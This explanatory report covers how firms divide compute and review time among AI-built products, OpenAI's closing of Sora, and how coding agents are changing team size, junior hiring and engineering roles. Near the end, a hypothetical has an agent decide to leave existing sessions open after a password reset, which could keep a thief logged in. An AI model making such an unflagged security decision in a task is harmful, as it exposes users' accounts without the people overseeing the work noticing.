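Some of these decisions will be wrong by chance. A product that only 20% of customers would come back to has about a 27% chance of passing this test, and a better one that 30% would come back to has about a 20% chance of failing. With 200 customers and a threshold of 50, both error rates fall to about 5%. But ten trials of that size would need 2,000 customers, or the same people would have to put up with several half-finished products. The General Partnership argues that when code is cheap, a gate should protect users' attention and the product's coherence, and limit the cost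 of integrating new code rather than the cost of building it. Running a small trial first and a larger one second is a reasonable compromise.

Investors also fund in rounds, but they make many bets partly because a few successes provide most of the profit. According to 500 Global's *Portfolio Construction in the Age of AI*, roughly one investment in 100 earns back the entire fund, and no evidence yet suggests that AI has changed this. If each investment independently has a 1% chance of doing so, a fund with 30 investments has a 26% chance of at least one success, and a fund with 100 has a 63% chance. A company's internal products may not have such lopsided returns. For example, the accounting company's late-payment reminders are unlikely to earn enough to cover everything else it has tried.

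### Dividing 14 units of compute

The company should divide compute among the surviving products according to how much each would gain from more of it. Suppose it has 14 units of compute for the next month. With *c* units, the scanner returns 3√*c*, the reminders return 2√*c* and the forecast returns √*c*. These returns diminish, so the scanner returns 3 with one unit but needs four units to return 6.

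By the marginal rule, the company should divide the compute so that another small amount would add the same return wherever it went. The return on the next bit of compute is the slope of each curve, so the best split satisfies:

*3 ÷ (2√c₁) = 2 ÷ (2√c₂) = 1 ÷ (2√c₃)*

The square roots must therefore be in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, and the amounts of compute in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1, which add up to 14. The total return is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, compared with 12.96 if each product gets a third of the compute. The scanner should get nine times as much compute as the forecast, although it is only three times as productive with the same amount.

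The team also has only 14 hours for people to review the work. The scanner handles tax documents, so each unit of compute spent on it needs two hours of review, while a unit spent on either of the other products needs one. The 9, 4 and 1 split would take 18 + 4 + 1 = 23 hours, so the team can't use it.

What matters now is the return on another hour of review, which for the scanner is half the return on another unit of compute:

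*3 ÷ (4√c₁) = 2 ÷ (2√c₂) = 1 ÷ (2√c₃), with 2c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 14*

The solution is about 3.3 units for the scanner, 5.9 for the reminders and 1.5 for the forecast.

| Product | Equal split | Best split | Best split with 14 hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 4.67 units, returning 6.48 | 9 units, returning 9 | 3.3 units, returning 5.46 |
| Reminders | 4.67 units, returning 4.32 | 4 units, returning 4 | 5.9 units, returning 4.86 |
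| Forecast | 4.67 units, returning 2.16 | 1 unit, returning 1 | 1.5 units, returning 1.21 |
| Total | 14 units, returning 12.96 | 14 units, returning 14 | 10.7 units, returning 11.53 |

The reminders now get more compute than the scanner, and about 3.3 units go unused. Buying more compute would not increase the return, but one more hour of review would add about 0.4. The team could also scale the old split down proportionally to fit into 14 hours, but that would return only 10.9. The biggest improvement would be an automatic check that cut the scanner's review time to one hour per unit. The team could then go back to the old split of 9, 4 and 1 and get the full return of 14.

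Human attention can be the limit even when a company has compute to spare. In this example, some compute goes unused if the team has less than about 18 hours for review, and more review time stops helping only above 23 hours.

Employees' attention seems to limit how much Anthropic can use agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Many now spend time on tools that show them what the agents are doing. A firm that pays retail prices for tokens may be limited by its budget before it is limited by attention.

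### Cheap trials and expensive products

Cheap prototypes make it worth trying ideas that will probably fail. Suppose a successful product would be worth $200,000 after development and maintenance costs. If a prototype costs $30,000, an idea needs at least a 15% chance of success to be worth trying. If the prototype costs $500 in tokens and $1,000 of somebody's time, the idea needs only a 0.75% chance.

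Lightspark's *We Built Companies Around the Cost of Building*, an essay from the payments company's design team, argues that the high cost of building used to determine which ideas companies built. A firm with twenty ideas and enough people to build three dropped the other seventeen, including a few good ones. If each idea has a 10% chance of being good, trying three gives a 27% chance of finding at least one good idea, and trying twenty gives an 88% chance. The essay also describes a simple tool for tracking investments that took more than a year to ship, mostly because of the research, debate and approvals around building it. It recommends that companies now build a prototype first and use it as evidence.

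Trying more long shots also lets more bad ideas pass by luck. Suppose a company tries 100 product ideas, and 30% of customers would come back to one of them but only 20% to each of the others. About 27 would pass the small trial with 40 customers, and all or all but one of those would be weak. After a second trial with 200 customers, one or two weak products would probably remain, along with the good one if it had survived. A company that tries ten times as many ideas therefore needs stricter tests, or it will keep many products that few customers want.

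Every product that the company keeps then needs security updates, answers to customers' questions, and fixes when another company's service changes. Lightspark's essay argues that none of this has become easier, even though creating software has. That slightly overstates the case, because agents can fix bugs and update old code, but a person still has to take responsibility for the customers' data. Bad software is the essay's smallest concern, because nobody uses it. The essay describes a tool that someone makes for seven people. Others connect it to their own work and add features, and a year later 400 people depend on it and nobody is sure who owns it.

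Upkeep also competes with new work for the same hours. Suppose the team with 14 hours of review already spends an hour on each of six older products. That leaves eight hours for the scanner, the reminders and the forecast, and the most the team can get from them falls from 11.5 to 8.7. Unless the six older products together return at least 2.8, the team would do better to close them. This is easy to miss because each product takes only an hour.

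Cutler expects AI to both help and hinder the retirement of old systems. It may make retiring them affordable, because agents can move customers and their data to something newer, but it may also make them just cheap enough to "tolerate forever". Lightspark proposes separating the decision to make something from the decision to commit to it. Almost anyone could make a prototype, but somebody would have to explicitly approve it before it touched customer data or became part of the product. A company could also give small internal tools an expiry date, so that they would be deleted unless someone decided to keep them.

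Products that contain AI models have another running cost. Congdon distinguishes the tokens that engineers use from the tokens that automated systems use while running, and expects use by automated systems to grow roughly in line with a product's use, as cloud computing bills do. A receipt scanner, for example, may query a model each time a customer scans a receipt. If the scanner succeeds, it will need more compute every month even if nobody changes its code, leaving less for new trials.

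### How AI laboratories divide their compute

Companies that develop AI models face a harder version of this choice, because the same computers can also produce their next model. Congdon writes that the next unit of compute can go to a research project, an engineer's agents, or a paying customer. Customers bring in money now, research may lead to a model that brings in more later, and agents that write code for experiments make the research compute more productive. A laboratory that took compute away from its engineers to serve more customers might earn more this month but release its next model late.

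Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in 2023.

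Anthropic estimated that, during one week in July, research and development driven by AI used about 12% of its AI research compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Congdon had guessed that engineers' tokens were a small fraction of research compute. The 12% is a rough check on this at best, since it may count different work, but it suggests that agents' share is no longer negligible. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how compute is divided as one way to let the public follow AI development, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor its figures. The July figures don't show how Anthropic arrived at this division or whether a different one would have been better.

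OpenAI has been more open about how difficult the choice is. In a video from late 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. A few months later, the company shut down a product.

### The compute that went to Sora

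OpenAI launched an app for its video generator, Sora, in September 2025. The app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen by 45%. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) notes that Sora was consuming a lot of compute. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that a week earlier Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told employees the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business use. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives April 26 as the closing date for the app and September 24 for the service that let developers build on the model.

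OpenAI shut Sora down to free computing for coding and business products, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tangermann relays in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*. Asplund, in *Why Sora failed*, connects the decision to competition from Anthropic's Claude Code. Sora had earned $1.4 million inside its app, compared with $1.9 billion for ChatGPT over the same period, according to estimates in AI Magazine's *Why is OpenAI Scrapping its AI Video Platform Sora?*. A gap of more than a thousandfold makes OpenAI's decision easy to understand, although ChatGPT also uses far more compute, so the figures don't establish which product earned more per unit of it.

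In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had ranked its possible products, with a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems at the top, and did not have enough compute even for those two. He added that deciding how to allocate compute causes more "pain" inside the company over time.

Sora was also difficult to keep because its models work very differently from the GPT models behind OpenAI's other products. Brockman said it was very hard to pursue both kinds at once. OpenAI kept image generation, which runs on GPT and so benefits from improvements to the main model. It also continued part of the Sora research for use in robotics, so not all of the freed compute went to coding. OpenAI does not appear to have said how much did.

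Closing Sora also ended, before any money changed hands, a deal in which Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for the product and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

The case also shows how hard it is to choose a stopping threshold. A rule based on first-month downloads would have kept Sora going, while one based on January downloads, or on revenue per unit of compute, might have ended it. Brockman describes a ranking by importance, made when compute was short, rather than a threshold that OpenAI had set before the launch.

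### Which firms allocate this way

No software firm appears to have published results from the whole cycle of trials, stopping thresholds, measurement and reallocation, though public evidence covers parts of it.

| Who | Practice or recommendation | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Practice | Closed Sora and moved compute to products it ranked higher |
| Anthropic | Practice | Divides compute among research, customers and its own agents; publishes some of the shares, but no expected returns by product |
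| Lightspark | Practice, by its own account | Brings working prototypes to design reviews and decides afterwards; gives no figures on returns |
| Shipper, The General Partnership | Prediction | Expect workers to become managers of models, or to act like investors and editors |
| Cutler | Suggestion | Offers a way to sort products, without results from a company that uses it |
| Greisner, Brown | Recommendation | Consultants who advise companies on such decisions |

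The two laboratories are unusual because they allocate a scarce supply of chips, and compute taken from one product is immediately useful to another. An ordinary software firm buys tokens as it needs them, so it can usually fund another promising trial without closing anything, as long as someone has time to look at the result.

### Where the comparison with investing fails

**Products share code and customers, so closing one can harm the others.** An investor, by contrast, can usually sell one company without harming the rest. At the accounting company, closing the forecast would lower the total return in the first example from 14 to about 13.5, after the scanner and the reminders took over its compute. If some businesses had chosen the company because it offered all three products, and their leaving cut the scanner's return by 15%, the total would fall to about 12.1. Shared code can also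 be undervalued. A login service earns nothing by itself, so it would look like the first thing to close. Cutler therefore judges a shared platform by whether it raises the value or lowers the carrying cost of the products that depend on it.

**Returns are hard to measure.** To find the best split, a company must know that the three products return 3√*c*, 2√*c* and √*c*. If it confused the best product with the worst, it would give the best 1 unit and the worst 9, for a total return of 10. An equal split, which requires no measurement, would return 12.96. Compared with an equal split, the best split returns only 8% more, while the mistaken one returns 23% less. The gain from measuring would be larger if the products differed more or if returns diminished more slowly.

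A weak product can also score well. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI always had the best numbers in programming competitions but fell behind on making its coding agent work in real, messy codebases, and began to take this seriously only around the middle of 2025. A company that allocated money by competition results would have missed the problem. Customers' payments are a better measure, but they arrive late, and it is hard to tell which part of a larger subscription a customer is paying for. Even Uber, which has much more data than a small firm, had trouble linking its use of AI to finished features.

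Compute can't always be divided freely among products, because some work, such as moving all invoices to a new database, has no value until it is finished. If the scanner needed eight units of compute before it produced any return, reviewing that work would take 16 hours, and the team with 14 hours couldn't do it. The team's best return from the other two products would be about 8.4, compared with 11.5 when it can give the scanner compute in small amounts. People are also harder to reassign than compute, since an engineer who has worked on payroll for years needs weeks to learn enough about receipt scanning to review it well.

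Laboratories are even less flexible, because they commit to compute years ahead. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its obligations remain. When demand exceeds what Anthropic has under long-term contracts, it buys short-term compute, which is more expensive. This came to $5.0 billion in one quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

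**Managers defend their projects.** Ending a project inside a firm means negotiating with its sponsor, whereas a venture investor can stop funding a company without having to work with its founders afterward. Brown notes that the sponsor often sits on the committee that reviews the project. Few firms have given one person the authority to overrule sponsors. In an IBM survey that Brown cites, only 18% of 1,667 senior AI executives said they had full control over AI investment decisions.

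A stop rule makes this easier because the sponsor agreed to it in advance, but the sponsor can still propose a threshold that almost any product would pass. An example is "at least ten customers open the scanner," since curious customers open most new things once. Someone outside the team should therefore check the threshold before the trial, as well as the result afterward.

A strict rule with an early date favors products that customers understand at once, and it can end one that takes months to become useful. The cash forecast needs several months of a customer's invoices before it is accurate, so a two-week trial would probably stop it even if it was good. For such a product, the first threshold could be a test on old data, such as whether the forecast would have predicted last year's cash to within 10%. If Ruiz wants to continue after a failed test, she can ask the sponsor to sign a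 new rule with a new date before the product gets more money.

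## Team size, job roles and hiring

Software managers have known for fifty years that doubling a team doesn't double its output, because its members have to keep one another informed. Three people with twenty agents might now write as much code as a large team used to. Companies that work this way may need fewer engineers, or engineers with different skills, and the first signs of both are appearing in their hiring.

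### Brooks's law and the claim that AI repeals it

Fred Brooks managed the development of an operating system for IBM's mainframes in the 1960s and described the experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). His best-known conclusion, Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people take time to become useful, and the people who train them have to stop their own work. Everyone also has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of *n* people contains this many pairs:

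*n(n − 1) ÷ 2*

A team of four contains 6 pairs of people, and a team of ten contains 45. If each pair talks for half an hour a week, each conversation takes up one working hour, half an hour for each person. The team of four therefore spends 6 of its 160 weekly working hours on these conversations, or about 4%, and the team of ten spends 45 of 400, or about 11%. A team of 50 would spend 1,225 of 2,000 hours, or about 61%, which is one reason companies divide their engineers into small teams.

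Casado and Nagaraj (2026), in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, argue that the law no longer holds because of AI. Martin Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Abhishek Nagaraj is a professor at Berkeley. They argue that modern AI improves mainly with more data and compute, not with more complicated engineering, so there is less to coordinate and investors can now turn money directly into output. They cite Andreessen Horowitz's internal data, in which the larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per full-time employee as other software and technology companies.

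The argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it is about companies that develop AI models. Casado and Nagaraj accept that Brooks's observation applies to traditional software. The accounting company can't improve its invoice export by training a larger model. Revenue per employee is also weak evidence about coordination, because it rises whenever customers want more of a product, however well the engineers work together. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and gains if other investors accept the argument.

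For ordinary software, a better argument is that agents let a team stay small. Suppose four engineers each direct five agents. The team has 26 relationships to maintain: 6 between pairs of engineers and 20 between engineers and their agents. A team of 24 people would have 276. The number stays at 26 only if one engineer's agents don't affect the work of another's. If one engineer's agents change how the product stores invoices while another's add currencies to the export, the two engineers have to talk or the export will break. In the worst case, every agent's work affects every other's, and the team has all 276 relationships to maintain.

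Lopopolo's team at OpenAI split its application into about 500 packages to keep its agents apart, but its seven engineers still needed a 45-minute meeting every day. These meetings took up about 26 hours of the team's time each week, or 9% if everyone worked 40 hours. New engineers made the team faster within two weeks because the agent already had the team's rules, so agents may weaken the part of Brooks's law that concerns training. They don't seem to have removed the part that concerns coordination. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The increase is 16% even among technical employees who manage nobody, though some of it comes from the company's growth.

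### When one of three engineers leaves

A very small team has a different weakness. *Optimizing Software Factories* (Tunguz, 2026) compares three ways a startup could spend the same engineering budget.

| Share of the budget spent on AI | Engineers | How the team works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 20 | A normal hierarchy, with human code review as the bottleneck |
| 50% | About 12 | Engineers break down problems and design solutions, and each manager has more people |
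| 90% | 3 | Agents write, review, test and release the code, and there are no managers |

When one engineer resigns, a team of 20 loses 5% of its people and a team of three loses 33%. The agents keep working, but the smaller team has lost a third of the knowledge needed to direct and correct them. Tunguz compares this to a factory, which runs at 70% to 90% of capacity so that one breakdown doesn't stop all production. He advises most startups not to go as far as the last row yet.

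A small team can easily overlook the risk of losing people because in most years nobody leaves. Suppose every engineer has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. A team of 20 loses about three people a year on average and gets used to it. A team of three has a 61% chance of losing nobody and a 39% chance of losing at least a third of its people. Writing decisions into the repository, as Lopopolo's team does, reduces the damage, but someone still has to know which rules are out of date.

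Participants at the June 2026 retreat that Thoughtworks reported on described a compromise in which pairs or trios supervise large numbers of agents but belong to groups of around ten people. The participants thought these larger groups were necessary for cohesion. The groups also give each pair or trio a few colleagues who know something about its work.

### What changed inside Anthropic

Wilmers and colleagues' study of Anthropic, published in October 2026, is the most detailed account of how agents change jobs at one company. The researchers, who work for the company, combined employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for several jobs, surveys, calendars, message patterns and interviewers' notes on applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees. The definitions in the table come from Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, and the weekly reading times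 come from Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026).

| Measure | How the researchers calculated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours per employee hour | Running time of sessions that employees started, including helper agents, compared with 40 hours a week per employee | 6 in August 2026; 19 in the research organization |
| Time agents spend waiting for a person | Share of the elapsed time in these sessions | About 80% |
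| Time needed to read a week of agents' output | 0.75 words per token, at 250 words a minute | Marketing 12 hours, legal 26, finance 43, engineering and research 424 |
| "Meta-work", or managing agents | A classifier's labels for 2,000 one-line chat summaries | Rose from 10% to 22% |
| Juniors among new technical hires | Employment records, from early 2025 to mid-2026 | Fell from 27% to 9% |
| Juniors among all technical staff | Same | Fell from 21% to 14% |

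At six agent hours for each employee hour, a person who works 40 hours a week has 240 agent hours. That is more than the 168 hours in a week because several agents run at once. The ratio measures time, so it doesn't show that agents do six times as much work as people. An hour an agent spends on an approach that fails counts as much as an hour it spends fixing a bug.

An engineer who spent 40 hours a week reading the agents' output would get through about 9% of it. Much of the rest is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but the engineer has to find the parts that matter. The agents are little help with this, and one engineer compared them to children because they report trivial problems as urgently as serious ones. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex systems, explains that the agents have no good model of what the engineer is doing, so they can't judge when to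 interrupt.

Employees respond by building tools and procedures for managing agents, which the study calls meta-work. It includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and making dashboards that show their progress. Some employees have an agent that sorts other agents' requests. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the number of written guides for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500. Meta-work makes up 22% of employees' sessions with Claude overall, and infrastructure staff have the highest share, at 29%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, wrongly describes the 22% as a share of employees' time. The two shares can differ because employees also spend time outside those sessions, such as in meetings.

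Engineers also made about five times as many commits as in December 2025. To separate the effect of agents from that of the company's growth, the researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted agents and 74 who did not. Code output rose after adoption, though the researchers note that adoption was not random. They also compared agents' code with code that the same person had written by hand in the same month and folder, and found that colleagues deleted or reverted both equally often. Zhou calls this comparison a controlled experiment, but the engineers chose which code to give to agents and may have kept the hardest parts for themselves.

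The junior share of technical staff had been slipping since early 2025, and advertisements for junior positions dropped sharply from December. In January 2026, the technical teams that used Claude most began to discuss needing fewer juniors. One employee said the improvement for performance engineers, who make software run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". By April, engineering and research teams had made junior positions a lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers in machine learning reported that AI had led them to cut back on hiring, as did one in five in software. Junior positions are now only 6% of those advertised in technical departments (Park). Juniors still make up about a quarter of hires in other departments, so the shift towards experienced people is not company-wide.

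*The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) points out that these figures are shares and that Anthropic tripled in size in a year. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of all employees. If a company with those shares grew from 1,000 employees to 3,000, its junior technical staff would rise from about 128 to 235, even though their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The junior share of new technical hires fell to a third of its earlier level, so the number of juniors hired each month fell unless technical hiring at least tripled.

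The researchers also ran a classifier over interviewers' scorecards for several thousand people hired since 2024. Interviewers now write more about autonomy and judgment and less about technical expertise and implementation skill. Hochstein's explanation is that agents can now do the well-defined tasks juniors usually carry out, but the company doesn't yet trust agents with a senior engineer's decisions. One manager at Anthropic, Felix Rieseberg, has dropped coding interviews because Claude does better in them than most applicants, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). It is less clear what should replace them. Hochstein suspects that Anthropic has no separate interview for judgment and still infers it from the usual coding and design exercises.

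### Why an AI laboratory may not be typical

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be an early indicator for the rest of the economy. Other companies may change in the same direction, but there are several reasons to doubt that they will change as much.

Anthropic has unusual access to its own models, and it can avoid layoffs more easily than most companies because it is growing fast. When AI took over the work of a team that wrote short texts for Anthropic's website, the team moved to writing prompts and evaluations for Claude. A company with flat sales might have had no other work for them. A well-known company with valuable shares can also fill its teams with senior engineers whom other companies trained, but not every company can do this at once.

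Anthropic also had a reason to publish impressive figures. The Guardian noted that the company could list on the stock market as early as November. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the newspaper that the report reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had checked it (Bot Mutiny). Anthropic has not released the underlying data. But advertising doesn't easily explain the least flattering findings, such as engineers being unable to keep up with their agents.

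A second study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position, as Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Similarly, the finance chief of ServiceNow, a business software company that may not have been in the study, told investors in October that the company can hire fewer people because it has become more efficient.

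Companies that buy Claude and agree to an interview with Anthropic are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most, so the two-thirds figure can't be generalized to all employers. The pattern is still plausible, since a company that leaves a position empty avoids paying severance and announcing layoffs. The pattern also means layoff figures will miss much of the effect.

### New roles, and who has created them

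Writers describe at least four roles for engineers who no longer write much code. Some companies have reorganized around one of these roles, but they seem to use the job titles much less often than conference speakers do.

A **product engineer** decides what to build and gets it built. The argument for the role is that once agents write the code, passing a request from a product manager to a designer to an engineer takes longer than the work itself. Andrew Ng, who runs an AI education company, writes that deciding what to build is becoming the bottleneck (Ng (2026), in *Open Questions About the Future of Software Engineering*). Anthropic has moved toward fewer product managers per engineer, although such a bottleneck might be expected to increase demand for them, and now has seventeen engineers for each product manager. Hochstein finds this surprising, but it makes sense if the engineers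 have taken over some of the product decisions.

Outside the laboratories, LinkedIn has combined the jobs more explicitly. In late 2025, Tomer Cohen, then its product chief, said the company would replace its training program for junior product managers with one for "product builders", who also learn to design and write code. At Lightspark, designers now bring working prototypes to reviews. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which sells coding agents, and neither company has published evidence that the combined job produces better products.

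A **harness owner** would maintain the instructions, tools and limits that every agent uses, though participants at the Thoughtworks retreat couldn't agree on who that should be. They reported that the best teams build their harness from agents' failures rather than writing it by hand. A routine reviews each session and proposes changes, and a person occasionally removes what is no longer useful. If this works, a small team may not need a full-time harness owner. Lopopolo's team shares the work, and at Orbital it appears to be part of ordinary engineering. In 2025, Walmart created an "agent builder" job for someone who makes AI tools for the company's merchandise buyers. The work is related, but it concerns one department's agents more than the rules for all agents.

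An **evaluator** writes the checks that decide whether an agent's work is good enough. Writers at Anthropic have moved to evaluations, which suggests that the job doesn't always require a programmer. Someone who has written greetings for a website, for example, knows what a good greeting looks like. But better checks can also reduce the number of reviewers needed. One company in the *Working with AI* interviews cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against the company's approval rules (Neely). Somebody has to write and correct those rules, but this takes far fewer people than applying them to every document.

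Engineers could govern what other people build. Rachel Laycock, the technology chief of Thoughtworks, describes this arrangement in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern* (Laycock, 2026), where "citizens" are people who are not engineers. Executives who have made a useful app over a weekend often ask her why the engineering teams aren't ten times faster. She answers that the app becomes a different kind of problem once the business depends on it. Someone must then know whether it protects customers' data, what happens when another service fails, and whether anybody will understand it in two years.

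Non-engineers at Anthropic have begun to build software. According to Zhou, they used AI for coding about twice per person per month in August 2025 and 90 times in May 2026. One salesperson spent three to four hours making a dashboard that would have taken engineers several days. If 400 employees at another company each made one such tool a month, and an engineer spent an hour reviewing each, the reviews would require two and a half full-time engineers. Laycock thinks it is a mistake to let people build something and then hand it to engineers to fix. She would rather have engineers provide platforms and guardrails that let others build safely. She says she is still testing this idea, and Thoughtworks sells the expertise she expects to become more valuable.

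### What the labor statistics show

The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly payroll data from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. The paper found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable.

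A relative decline can be larger than the actual one. If employment of young people in jobs less exposed to AI grew by 10%, a relative decline of 16% would mean a fall of about 8% in the exposed jobs. The researchers also adjusted for events that affect a whole company, so a firm that cuts jobs of every kind because of high interest rates shouldn't distort the result. AI is a plausible cause because the decline occurred mainly where AI replaces tasks rather than assisting people, and it remained even with technology companies excluded. But companies that hired too many young programmers during the pandemic may have corrected this without reducing their other staff, and the adjustment wouldn't account for that.

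In July, however, Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and co-author of the employment study, had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. An earlier Anthropic paper, from March, found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations but a tentative slowdown in hiring at ages 22 to 25, according to TechInformed. These results are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and a graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of a software company doesn't count as unemployed.

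Ng cites a report by the trading firm Citadel Securities that job postings for software engineers were rising rapidly in the spring of 2026, and considers this encouraging for other professions. He acknowledges that new graduates were struggling to find jobs. More postings don't necessarily help graduates if companies want experienced engineers, as Anthropic's postings show.

Fewer students now enroll in computer science at American universities. The decline reflects what students and their parents expect from the job market. Those expectations depend partly on news about AI, so the decline isn't independent evidence that the jobs are disappearing.

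### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

According to the blog Live in the Future, employers attributed more job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, when the total was about 67,600. They attributed 38,579 in May alone. Over the same five months, American employment in software development and related high-tech work fell by only about 7,000. The job-cut and employment figures cover different industries, and many people who lose a job find another, so announced cuts are a poor measure of how many jobs remain.

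An employer's explanation may also be untrue. A company looks more modern and better run if it blames AI for a layoff than if it blames its own excessive hiring. Ng thinks a large fraction of the layoffs blamed on AI were "AI washing" by companies whose operations AI had hardly changed. The bank Barclays plans to cut about 5,000 jobs, roughly 5% of its staff. Its executives cite productivity gains from AI, but the trade union Unite says AI is an excuse (Bot Mutiny).

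High-tech employment in the United States peaked in 2023 and has since fallen by 4.5%. Coding agents can't explain the first part of that decline because they came into wide use only in 2025. High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom fit the timing better. Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, has found that conditions in AI-exposed jobs began to worsen before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and he sees no major change that coincides with its launch.

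Frank's finding doesn't rule out a later effect, since ChatGPT could do little of a programmer's work in 2022. The stronger evidence for an effect of agents comes from Anthropic, where the teams that used AI most were the first to discuss needing fewer junior engineers, and some managers said they were hiring less because of AI while the company was still growing. Agents have probably reduced the hiring of junior engineers at companies that use them heavily. They don't yet seem to have reduced the total number of engineering jobs by much, and most of the earlier layoffs had other causes.

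### How juniors would learn judgment

Companies that hire fewer junior engineers still want senior engineers with good judgment, and most seniors developed that judgment by doing junior work. Participants in several sessions at the Thoughtworks retreat worried about an "apprenticeship crisis". If senior engineers work only with agents, juniors lose the practice that teaches people what good software looks like and what tends to go wrong in a live product.

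Some of this seems to have happened already. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they described fewer opportunities for mentoring because juniors took their questions to Claude instead of colleagues. One company in the *Working with AI* interviews decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query the database themselves with AI. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question by writing such queries and defending the results. An executive who has never done this may not notice, for example, that a revenue figure counts refunds twice.

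Agents also weaken a company's incentive to train junior engineers. Suppose a junior engineer costs $150,000 a year and does routine work worth $130,000. The company in effect pays $20,000 a year to train a future senior engineer. If an agent can do the same work for $10,000, the junior's work is worth only that much to the company, and the cost of training rises to $140,000 a year. If the engineer leaves after two years, the company has lost $280,000 instead of $40,000, and a competitor gets a trained engineer without paying for the training. Each company therefore does better by hiring engineers trained elsewhere, but if every company does this, the supply of senior engineers eventually shrinks. Hochstein has the same worry, and Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called Anthropic's approach "shortsighted" (Bot Mutiny).

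Juniors can use agents too, which the example leaves out. A junior who directs agents well may soon do work worth more than the old routine tasks, and may learn faster by seeing more projects. But in Anthropic's January trial, engineers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar library than those who worked without AI. How much juniors learn probably depends in part on whether they have to understand the result or only get it merged.

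Thoughtworks recommends remedies that aim to ensure this. One is mob-pairing, in which several people work on the same problem so that juniors can watch how a senior questions an agent's proposal. Another is adding learning checkpoints to a project. At the accounting company, a junior might have to explain, before anyone merges the password reset, why the page shows the same message for unregistered addresses. Thoughtworks gives no results for either practice. Both take a lot of the attention that agents have made scarce. For example, four people who spend two hours on one problem use eight person-hours that could have gone to reviewing other work.

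LinkedIn's program instead hires beginners directly into the combined job. Anthropic mainly supports people it already employs, by giving them shares, tracking which jobs are at risk and moving people to new positions. Wilmers and colleagues admit that none of this directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, and call for government policy on retraining and income support. The shares could help a little if employees receive them over several years, because engineers would then have a reason to stay after the company has paid to train them.

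## Whether agents will also take over planning and judgment

A junior engineer may need ten years to develop a senior's judgment, so training one makes sense only if people will still be making the important decisions then. People make most of those decisions now, but agents take on larger pieces of work every few months, and forecasters disagree about how much they will eventually take on.

### Who decides what now

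Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

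Every decision counts equally in these percentages. If an engineer makes seven planning decisions about the password reset and Claude makes three, the engineer's share is 70%. It is still 70% if one of Claude's decisions was to leave existing sessions open after the reset, which could keep a thief logged in and matter more than the other nine decisions.

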